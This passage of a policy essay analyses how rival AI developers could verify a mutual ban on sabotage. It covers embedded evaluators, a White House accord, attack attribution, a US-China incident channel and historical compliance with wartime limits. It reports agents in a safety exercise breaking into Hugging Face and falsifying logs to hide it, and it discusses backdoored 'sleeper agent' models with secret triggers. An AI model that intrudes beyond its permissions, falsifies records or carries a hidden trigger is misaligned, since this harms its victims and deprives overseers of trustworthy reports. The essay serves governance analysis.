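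Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are meant to see this material and publish their conclusions. This is much the same trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, with commercial secrets in place of military ones. It also made the terms hard to settle. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. Anthropic has given other evaluators less access than it gave METR, and those on the lowest of its three access levels need its approval to publish.

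### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards.

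According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Google's and xAI's auditors could therefore examine different things in different ways, and a rival would struggle to compare the results. Amodei's plan would require more, because its evaluators would work inside the company continuously, while an auditor could satisfy the Accord by visiting once a year.

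One clause of the Accord comes close to limiting methods. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies promise to stop their models from hacking or from getting into technical systems "in unintended ways". This covers an AI system that breaks into a competitor's computers against its developer's wishes, but doesn't clearly cover one that does so on its developer's instructions, because that access would be intended. Hacking laws already forbid American firms from attacking each other this way, but the Accord adds no promise against it.

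### Whether one rival could check another

Neither arrangement lets one company check another. OpenAI can read what METR publishes about Anthropic, but it has no right to choose the evaluators, question them or see what Anthropic has removed. CNA notes that outside experts doubt the evaluators' independence because the companies select them. The evaluators also mainly assess whether a company's models are safe, not whether the company has deceived or sabotaged a competitor.

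Embedded evaluators could still become the basis for such checks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as expecting voluntary standards between companies to work better if embedded evaluators can verify them. Suppose companies A and B agreed to let each other put a fixed list of questions to the evaluators working inside them. A might ask whether B's published test scores matched its internal records. B's evaluators would answer yes or no, which would tell A whether B had forged its results without revealing how B's model worked. This would give A and B some of what engineers hope to get from sealed chips, and it could begin now. But it would depend on B showing the evaluators all its records, and six people can't read everything a large company produces.

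American companies could set up embedded evaluators fairly easily, although competitors that also wanted to agree on how fast to develop AI might need an exemption from antitrust law, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. A law would hold companies to the arrangement even when it became inconvenient, though only within the United States.

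No Chinese developer has joined either arrangement. China's government would be unlikely to accept METR's word about an American company, and an American company would be even less likely to let an evaluator from Beijing work in its offices. The two sides might be able to use a pair of evaluators, one trusted by each, who had to agree on every answer, much like the paired processors in a flexHEG. Such a pair could expose forged test results at A's headquarters, but would be much less likely to learn that A had asked its contact at B's software supplier to corrupt B's training data.

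## Can sabotage be traced to a rival's decision?

If A gets its contact at the software supplier to corrupt B's data, B will probably notice only when a training run goes wrong. To accuse A of breaking the ban, B then has to prove that there was an attack, that A was involved and that A's leaders ordered it. If B can't prove all three, A can break the ban without being punished. B may also be wrong about one of them and retaliate against a rival that kept its promise.

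### An attack or a fault

Large training runs often break down. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, about one every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Sabotage that looks like one of these faults may never raise suspicion. Iranian engineers faced this problem at the Natanz uranium enrichment plant, where the Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. By the time security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, the plant had probably replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. Many researchers and journalists blame the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

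Suppose that 5 per cent of B's serious failures are sabotage. After one failure, investigators find a trace, such as an unexplained change to a data file. They would find such a trace in 60 per cent of sabotage cases, but also in 6 per cent of ordinary faults, because engineers sometimes forget to record changes. The trace is ten times as common in sabotage cases as in ordinary faults, so B might mistake it for proof.

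Out of 1,000 failures, 50 would be sabotage, and 30 of those would leave the trace. The other 950 would be ordinary faults, and 57 of those would leave it too. Only 30 of the 87 failures with a trace would therefore be sabotage. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(sabotage | trace) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.06) ≈ 0.34

If B retaliated at this point, it would be mistaken about two times in three.

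The answer depends heavily on the prior probability of sabotage. If B distrusted A enough to put it at 20 per cent, the same trace would raise it to 71 per cent. Two honest investigators who started with different priors could therefore examine the same file and disagree about whether anyone had attacked B.

B could wait for more evidence before retaliating. The table covers hypothetical cases in which investigators look for up to three kinds of trace, each as common as the first, and B retaliates only if they find every kind they looked for.

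| Traces B requires | Sabotage it answers, out of 50 cases | Faults it mistakes for sabotage, out of 950 | Share of its retaliation that is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 57 | 66% |
| Two | 18 | 3 | 16% |
| Three | 11 | Fewer than 1 | 2% |

B makes far fewer mistakes if it waits for three traces, but it then leaves 39 of the 50 attacks unanswered. In the earlier model of repeated play, this would deter A about as weakly as detecting one attack in five. The figures also assume the traces are independent. If a careless engineer could leave all three at once, B would learn much less from finding the second and third than the table implies.

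### From the attack to the order

Suppose that, after finding two traces, B is 84 per cent sure of sabotage. Its investigators are 70 per cent sure that any saboteur worked for A, and 60 per cent sure that a saboteur working for A would have had orders from A's leadership. The probability that A's leadership ordered an attack is then 0.84 × 0.70 × 0.60, or about 35 per cent. B is back to roughly one in three, even though it judged each step more likely than not.

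International law has its own test for the last step. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their orders. It is also responsible for what private individuals do on its instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice applied a strict version of this test. The United States had paid, armed and trained the contra rebels, but the court did not hold it responsible for their crimes because the evidence did not show that it controlled the operations in which the contras committed them. Under this test, A's state could fund a group that sabotages B without being responsible for the sabotage itself.

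In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States and China, agreed that states should substantiate accusations about cyberattacks. The group added that even if an attack appears to come from a state's territory, that may not be enough to attribute it to that state. This caution is sensible because attackers often work through other people's computers, but the group did not say how much evidence would be enough.

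### Accusing a government in public

Investigators usually begin with the attackers' code, the servers they used and the hours they worked. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), describe how analysts work from the technical details of an intrusion towards establishing who was responsible and why. The later stages need intelligence and political judgement as well as computer forensics. Rid and Buchanan regard attribution as a matter of degree and think its quality depends on the skill, time and money a state puts into it.

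Security companies often publish their findings first. A government may then make its own accusation, usually together with allies, and follow it with sanctions or criminal charges. After hackers destroyed data at Sony Pictures in November 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea within a month. Several security researchers were unconvinced because the FBI had published little of its evidence. The New York Times reported in January 2015 that American intelligence had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, which would explain why officials were so confident but said so little.

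One reason to leave espionage out of a ban on sabotage is that A's state can find out much more easily whether B ordered an attack if it has spies in B's government. But it can't show the evidence to anyone else without exposing the spies, so B's government can always deny the charge.

Attackers also plant false evidence. The malicious software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea had a feature that matched a North Korean group's work. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky concluded that somebody had forged the match, and in 2020 US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A third developer could frame A in the same way, and would gain if A and B then wrecked each other's projects.

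Thorough attribution can be slow. In February 2018, the United States and Britain blamed Russia's military for the destructive NotPetya attack, which had spread around the world eight months earlier. If B expects a decisive lead to emerge within a year, it may feel unable to wait that long.

### An investigator that no government controls

Several organisations have proposed an independent body to attribute attacks. *Stateless Attribution* (2017), by John Davis and colleagues at RAND, recommends a consortium of technical and policy experts from companies, universities and research institutes, with no governments as members. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called that year for an organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency to investigate attacks by states and publish the evidence. A and B would both have more reason to believe such a body than to believe each other.

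The main objection is that an independent body would lack the best evidence. Intelligence agencies would seldom share what their spies had learned, and without it investigators might trace an attack to a particular building but be unable to show who ordered it. Victims might also refuse access to their systems. An AI developer would have a strong reason to refuse, because investigators would need to see its training data, code and records of the failed training run, which are among its most valuable secrets.

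An accused government can also reject the findings. In 2018 members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted, over Russia's opposition, to let its staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In 2020 the investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in 2017. Syria and Russia dismissed the report. The finding still gave other governments an agreed basis for action, so such a body can be useful even when the accused denies its findings.

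The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr argues in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020) that a central body should supplement, not replace, the present mix of governments, companies and researchers. Several investigators can check one another's work, whereas a single body's mistake might go unnoticed. She would also require any government that makes a public accusation to release enough evidence for others to corroborate it.

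A and B might do best to start with a body that has the narrower task of determining whether a failed run was an attack or a fault. Governments would decide who was responsible. B could let a few vetted experts examine the failure on its own premises and report one agreed answer. This would not establish who gave an order, but in the example above it would prevent most of the mistaken retaliation.

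### Attacks that nobody ordered

Attribution has so far meant looking for a person who decided to attack. An AI agent, which is an AI system that acts on its own in computer systems to carry out a task, can now do the damage without anyone deciding to attack.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models took part in the attack during a safety exercise and tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the exercise was scored. If that is right, nobody at OpenAI ordered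 the attack, so evidence about the company's leaders could not have revealed an order.

OpenAI still drew attention. It contained the agents and later paused some of its training for two weeks. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the company, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. Australia also said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into websites, including an Australian government site.

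Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company blamed misconfigured tests, and misconfiguring a test by mistake is very different from deciding to attack the organisations.

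Suppose one of B's agents deletes A's training data. B's leadership may have ordered it. A manager may have told the agent to "make sure we finish before A", without thinking about what the agent might do. The agent may have acted against its instructions during a test, or an outsider may have hijacked it. The damage would look the same to A in every case, and B's records would not reliably show which of these happened if the agent could alter them.

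The law has trouble with such cases too. The main American hacking statute requires a person to have intended at least the intrusion, so prosecutors may have nobody to charge when an agent breaks in on its own. A victim could still sue for negligence, but would have to show that the developer had been careless. A cynical developer could exploit this by giving an agent a broad goal and few restrictions, expecting it to attack a rival, and keeping no record of that expectation.

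The ban drafted earlier partly solves this problem, because it makes intruders responsible even for damage they did not intend. It should also make each party responsible for the AI agents it runs. If B's agent deletes A's data, B would have to stop the agent, preserve the records and pay for the loss, whether or not anyone ordered the deletion. A would need proof of an order only before taking stronger measures, such as suspending the agreement. This gives B a reason to control its agents without forcing A to treat every accident as a hostile act.

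B could help clear itself by keeping a record of its agents' instructions and actions that neither the agents nor the staff directing them can change. Embedded evaluators might hold a copy. A complete record would make an accident easier to prove, and if B refused to show the relevant part after an attack, A would have some reason to suspect that B ordered it.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

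Changing how the agents themselves behave could also reduce the problem. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should comply with a broad set of laws, including the core parts of criminal and constitutional law. An agent would be loyal to the people it works for but refuse to break the law for them. O'Keefe and colleagues think current AI systems can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so there is no need to translate statutes into computer code, as earlier scholars had imagined doing.

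O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, much as it does on companies, without necessarily granting the agents rights. They do not want to rely only on punishing the people who use an agent. Officials and employees sometimes refuse illegal orders, partly because they fear punishment themselves, and their refusal can stop a crime before it happens, a check that an obedient agent would remove.

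An agent that followed only B's national law might still agree to sabotage A, because a government can authorise its own intelligence services to do things abroad that would be crimes at home. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi extend the idea of law-following agents to ones that states would design to comply with particular treaties. If a treaty banned sabotage, B's agents would refuse to damage A's project even if B's government told them to.

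AI agents that refuse to commit sabotage could ease the commitment problem that James Fearon described. If such agents do most of B's technical work by the time it is far ahead, then to carry out sabotage B's leaders will need to find willing people or retrain the agents. Both take time and involve more people who might report the plan. B's promise not to commit sabotage would then depend less on its leaders' intentions, because it would be harder to break.

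Treaty-following agents would also make an attack stronger evidence that a rival's leaders ordered it. Suppose that in a given year there is a 2 per cent chance that B's leaders order sabotage, and a 6 per cent chance that B's agents damage A's project without orders. If an attack comes from B, the chance that it was ordered is 2/(2 + 6), or 25 per cent, ignoring the small chance of both. Now suppose better training cuts the chance of unordered damage to 0.5 per cent, while the chance of ordered sabotage stays at 2 per cent because B's leaders can still use people or altered agents. There would be fewer attacks, and the chance that any given one was ordered would rise to 80 per cent.

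But treaties are often vague, and an agent has to interpret them. If B's government tells an agent to cut off A's rented computers, the agent must decide whether 29 days' notice is close enough to 30. B will want an interpretation that favours B. The states could publish a list of worked cases for the agents to follow, and have the agents refuse doubtful orders until a joint commission has ruled. This would suit a ban on sabotage better than agents in a fast-moving military crisis.

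### Proof of how an agent was built

A gains little from B's treaty-following agents unless it can verify that they follow the treaty. The simplest check is to test them. Evaluators could put an agent in simulated situations where sabotage would help it, order it to commit sabotage and count how often it complied. If it refused in all of 3,000 independent tests, the evaluators could be 95 per cent confident that it would comply less than once in 1,000 similar situations. But B's agents might face 100,000 such situations, and a rate just under one in 1,000 would still mean about 100 breaches.

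The result also applies only to situations like those in the tests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. B could similarly train an agent to refuse every order to commit sabotage unless the order contained a secret phrase, which A's evaluators would almost certainly never guess.

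They could learn more by inspecting how B trained the agent and on what data. They would then have to confirm that B was using the model they had inspected, perhaps with the sealed chips described earlier. B could also alter the agent later with a little more training, so they would have to keep checking for as long as B used it.

Even perfect proof about one agent would not protect A from others. B could run an unrestricted agent in a hidden data centre, or ask a person to do the work. A would therefore need information about B's computing equipment as well as its models. For now, treaty-following agents protect much better against accidents than against a government that has decided to cheat, because a developer that wants to avoid accidents has no reason to build in a secret phrase.

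### The US-China incident channel

Until developers can prevent such accidents, governments need a quick way to explain them. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for this. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the White House refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese government to "AI incidents". Both also announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

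The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) says Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent lead it and held the first round during trade talks in September. Its leaders are senior officials who already meet regularly, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could disrupt it.

The channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents. Bessent has described its purpose as preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has published a definition of a serious incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was also unclear what notice each would owe the other.

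Before the summit, the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 reported in *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) that China and the United States wanted a common understanding of major risks such as out-of-control agents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without authorisation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

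Triolo's trigger would be more useful for a ban on sabotage. If one of A's agents enters B's training systems and leaves without doing damage, B may still conclude that A is preparing an attack. A threshold based on harm would let A avoid reporting the kind of incident B is most likely to misread. The governments could avoid too many trivial alerts by limiting this rule to AI developers, critical infrastructure and government systems.

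### Staffing, follow-up and trust in an alert

As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both countries' leaders. She distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, but those who receive an alert will often not know which has occurred.

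玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that China and the US must settle which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. The last point matters most for attribution. If both sides had agreed to report an AI agent's intrusion within 24 hours, a side's failure to report one would be evidence against it. Without a deadline, that side could say it was still investigating.

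Governments can share only the information they have. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Some states have passed such laws, but federal bills have stalled, and the White House Accord does not require reports to regulators or set deadlines for them. China's government has much more power over its companies, but it divides oversight of AI among several agencies and has no specialised central body for AI safety. The main federal testing centre in the United States has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute.

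OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public. If the victim had been a Chinese developer, Washington could not have sent a useful explanation during that week, even through a fully staffed channel. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, said it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

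An alert is convincing only if a guilty government would be unlikely to send it. Suppose B's state detects agents from A's country in a data centre and thinks there is an even chance that someone ordered the intrusion. A's state sends a message calling it an accident. If A's state would send that message after 90 per cent of accidents, but also after 60 per cent of ordered attacks, the chance that the intrusion was ordered falls only from 50 to 40 per cent. If the message had to include the agents' instructions and enough technical detail to shut them out, A's state might send it after only 10 per cent of ordered attacks, because it would ruin them. If it would still send the message after 90 per cent of accidents, the chance that the intrusion was ordered would fall to 10 per cent.

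But detailed alerts would expose secrets. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. They could agree in advance to share only a few facts, such as which systems an agent had reached and how to block it, and not how its developer built it.

American companies are under some pressure to prevent intrusions. In December the White House and the companies that signed the Accord set deadlines for carrying it out, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. By 31 December 2026 each company must have its internal team and outside auditor in place and explain how it will introduce the promised controls on intrusions. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. None of the published deadlines covers reporting incidents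 to the government.

The November summit in Shenzhen produced an understanding on human control of military AI, but no published rules for the channel. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the AI dialogue was set for 27 November, and neither government appears to have published any results by early December. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami that month. Until the two governments settle what counts as an incident and how quickly to report it, a government that finds a rival's agents in its systems can use the channel to ask for an explanation, but will have no agreed right to receive one.

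## Have hostile rivals kept such limits before?

Countries at war usually have even less reason to trust each other than A and B do, and no court can make them keep their promises. Yet they have mostly kept some limits on how they fight, such as the ban on chemical weapons, and often ignored others, such as the rules that protect civilians. These wartime limits, and a few that rivals accepted in peacetime, are the closest precedents for a ban on sabotage.

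### Compliance in a century of wars

In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), the political scientist James Morrow tried to explain why states keep some of these laws and break others. His later book draft, *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), describes his data and methods. The data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion, which began in 1899, to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow and his assistants divided each war into pairs of enemies and rated how each side treated the other on nine issues, including poison gas, prisoners, civilians and conduct at sea. Germany's treatment of French prisoners in the First World War would be one case, and France's treatment of German prisoners another. The ratings reflect how serious the violations were and how often they happened.

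Morrow had evidence for 947 cases. States complied fully in 41 per cent of them and committed only minor or infrequent violations in another 32 per cent. They often committed major violations in 21 per cent, and almost completely ignored the rules in the remaining 6 per cent.

Enemies usually complied to a similar degree, with ratings on a four-level scale differing by no more than one level in over 90 per cent of cases. Since each side's conduct may influence the other's, a simple comparison would exaggerate how strongly states respond to their enemies. Morrow corrected for this with instrumental variables, replacing the enemy's actual conduct with a prediction based on other factors. States still responded to their enemies, and did so between 28 and 162 per cent more strongly when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. If the enemy went from full compliance to none, a state that shared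 a treaty with it typically dropped about one level.

Formally, states must follow some of these rules even if the enemy breaks them. The Geneva Conventions, for example, require protection "in all circumstances". But as the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026) points out, people still expect restraint from both sides, and this affects what they think is fair.

The kind of rule mattered about as much as reciprocity. States complied best with the ban on chemical and biological weapons, followed by the rules on ceasefires, conduct at sea and bombing. They complied worst with the rules on prisoners and civilians. Morrow attributes this to who can break each rule. Soldiers can't use gas unless their commanders supply it, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian. When soldiers disobey orders and break a rule, the enemy may retaliate because it thinks their government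 has abandoned the rule.

First violations tended to come early. The risk that a state would break a rule for the first time on a given day fell by more than half within a month, and to about an eighth of its original level within a year. This may be partly because the states most willing to cheat did so at once. In about five-sixths of cases where one side broke a rule, the other broke it too within five days, though Morrow's data can't show that all of these were retaliation.

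When states retaliated, they also seem to have broken the same kind of rule their enemy had broken. Morrow found little sign, for example, that states answered the mistreatment of prisoners by attacking civilians. He considers this evidence weak because his method would miss occasional cases.

In the Second World War, Germany treated Western prisoners far better than Soviet ones. About 4 per cent of its Western prisoners died in captivity, compared with 57 per cent of its Soviet prisoners, according to *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's book. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the relevant treaties, while the Soviet Union had not. The example fits Morrow's theory but is a poor test of it, because Nazi leaders planned the war in the east as a racial war of conquest and would probably have treated Soviet prisoners brutally even under a shared treaty.

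### Treaties and civilian deaths

A similar study, *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006), reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It estimated how many civilians each side killed intentionally in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003, then used regression analysis to test whether states that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer. It found no evidence that they did, even when the state was a democracy or both sides had joined. The result held when the analysis excluded the world wars, and again when it excluded military occupations.

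The military situation explained much more. States killed significantly more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition, in wars against guerrillas, and when they wanted to conquer territory or had other expansive aims. Valentino and colleagues conclude that states kill civilians when they think it will force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Valentino and colleagues studied only the treatment of civilians, where Morrow found the worst compliance. Morrow's main result combines eight issues, including gas and conduct at sea, where compliance was better. Civilians can't usually retaliate, so reciprocity protects them less than it protects soldiers.

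They also measured different things. Suppose a treaty reduces the number of civilians a state kills from 200,000 to 100,000. Valentino and colleagues would count half as many deaths, but Morrow would probably still give the state his lowest rating. If a treaty instead stops a small army from committing a few hundred murders, his rating might improve a lot while the total number of deaths hardly changes.

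Morrow also makes a fairly modest claim about treaties. In a simple comparison, he found little difference in conduct between states that had ratified a treaty and states that hadn't. When both enemies had ratified, the biggest change was that each responded more strongly to the other's conduct, which could mean less violence if both held back but more if one didn't.

The studies disagree about democracies. Morrow found that democracies complied better once they had ratified a treaty, while Valentino and colleagues found no such effect on civilian deaths. Downes (2007) found in *Restraint or Propellant?* that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants in a war. That fits Morrow's observation that democracies carried out most of the large bombing campaigns of the twentieth century, which no ratified treaty specifically covered. A and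 B therefore shouldn't assume that a democratic government will hold back from methods the rules don't cover.

### Submarines, bombers and gas

In the Second World War, Britain and Germany kept one limit and abandoned two others. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared the three in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), using documents from Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union.

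A 1936 protocol, which Germany had accepted, barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship until its passengers and crew were in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Hours after Britain declared war on 3 September 1939, a German submarine torpedoed the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than 100 people. The submarine's captain had apparently mistaken it for an armed ship and acted against his orders. Germany denied responsibility, and a Nazi newspaper accused Winston Churchill of arranging the sinking. The German navy then relaxed its restrictions step by step, and by August 1940 it allowed its submarines to sink almost any ship near Britain without warning.

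The limit on bombing was much vaguer. States had drafted rules on air warfare in 1923 but never adopted them. On 1 September 1939 Franklin Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians from the air, and Britain and Germany both agreed, provided their enemies did the same. Germany bombed Warsaw that month and Rotterdam in May 1940, after which Britain began bombing industry in the Ruhr. In August German aircraft hit central London, apparently by mistake, and Britain bombed Berlin the next night. Both sides were soon bombing cities on a large scale.

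Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other in combat during the Second World War, although Germany murdered huge numbers of people with gas in its camps. Both had ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. Britain still prepared to use gas against a German invasion in 1940. By the end of the war Germany had nerve agents, which the Allies lacked, but it didn't use them even as it faced total defeat.

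In *Which norms matter?* (1997), Legro argues that the beliefs and habits of each country's armed forces explain the difference better than the strength of the international rules does. Many British air officers thought the purpose of an air force was to bomb the enemy's homeland, and German submarine officers wanted to attack trade. Army officers in both countries disliked gas because it was hard to control and slowed an advance. The submarine case supports Legro's argument, because the rule on submarines was the most detailed of the three and still failed.

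Fear of retaliation explains part of the pattern too. Britain depended on imports by sea far more than Germany did, so British submarines couldn't do equal damage in return. Either side could have answered a gas attack with gas, and by 1944 the Allies' control of the air left German cities badly exposed. German leaders also seem to have believed, wrongly, that the Allies had nerve agents of their own. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, where the victims couldn't retaliate with gas.

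But fear of retaliation can't explain the bombing, since each air force could hit the other side's cities and both did. Legro's explanation helps here, because British air officers expected bombing to win wars and so had a stronger reason to start. If he is right, A would need to know whether B's security services see sabotage as a normal part of their work, which it couldn't learn from the treaty.

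### The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither country's government would "conduct or knowingly support" the cyber theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets, to give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge didn't cover other espionage, so a Chinese agency could still steal the plans of an American fighter aircraft for the Chinese air force, but not a commercial engine design for a Chinese manufacturer. The two governments also agreed to regular ministerial talks on cybercrime.

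In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that network break-ins by groups it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. It had examined 262 break-ins by 72 such groups, some of which were still attacking companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

The fall began around mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge can't have started it. FireEye pointed to several earlier events. Security researchers had exposed Chinese hacking groups, most prominently in a 2013 report by Mandiant, which FireEye later bought. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which probably made it harder for military hackers to steal secrets on the side for private customers.

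The threat of sanctions may explain why China made the pledge. In the weeks before Xi's visit, American newspapers reported that Obama's officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had benefited from theft. China may have given up little by making the promise, because it already wanted tighter control over its hackers.

Some of the fall may not have been real. FireEye would have found it harder to detect hackers who had become more skilful or who broke into a target through one of its suppliers. China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, also seems to have taken over work from the military, using different groups and methods. CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government tried to break into American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the weeks after the pledge, beginning the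 next day.

In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the U.S. National Security Agency, accused China of breaking the pledge outright. The following month, U.S. prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

The pledge, together with indictments and threatened sanctions, probably helped keep commercial theft down for a year or two. It's hard to say more than that, because the Trump administration was already starting a trade war with China when the accusations resumed. China may have thought it had less to lose by stealing, and American officials had more reason to publicise breaches. The United States couldn't easily retaliate in kind, because it said it didn't steal secrets for its own companies. It relied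 instead on penalties that it could threaten without a pledge.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, a few weeks before the Moscow summit. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on the agent's intended use, since a laboratory might grow the same anthrax to test a vaccine or to fill a bomb. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

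The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but secretly developed weapons. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

The Soviet Union kept a very large breach of the Biological Weapons Convention mostly hidden for nearly twenty years. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth and said so in 1980, but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the weapons programme, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

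The two governments also valued these weapons differently. Richard Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. Soviet planners evidently saw more use for them. The United States couldn't threaten to respond in kind because it had destroyed its own stocks.

American deception may have contributed to the breach. The historian Raymond Garthoff has described how the United States used double agents to convince the Soviet Union that it was secretly continuing its own biological weapons work. If Soviet leaders believed this, they thought they were matching a rival that had already cheated. Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered, and the Soviet Union also had its own reasons for the programme.

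### Attacks on infrastructure in peacetime

The UN group of experts that discussed attribution in 2015 also proposed eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One norm is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, such as power grids, or stops it from serving the public. The group included experts from the United States, Russia and China, and the UN General Assembly endorsed its report that December.

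In the same month, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. In 2020, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia denied involvement. Russia had already seized Crimea and was backing an armed rebellion in eastern Ukraine, so one can dispute whether a peacetime norm applied. The norm also covers only activity contrary to a state's "obligations under international law", and states disagree about what those obligations require in cyberspace.

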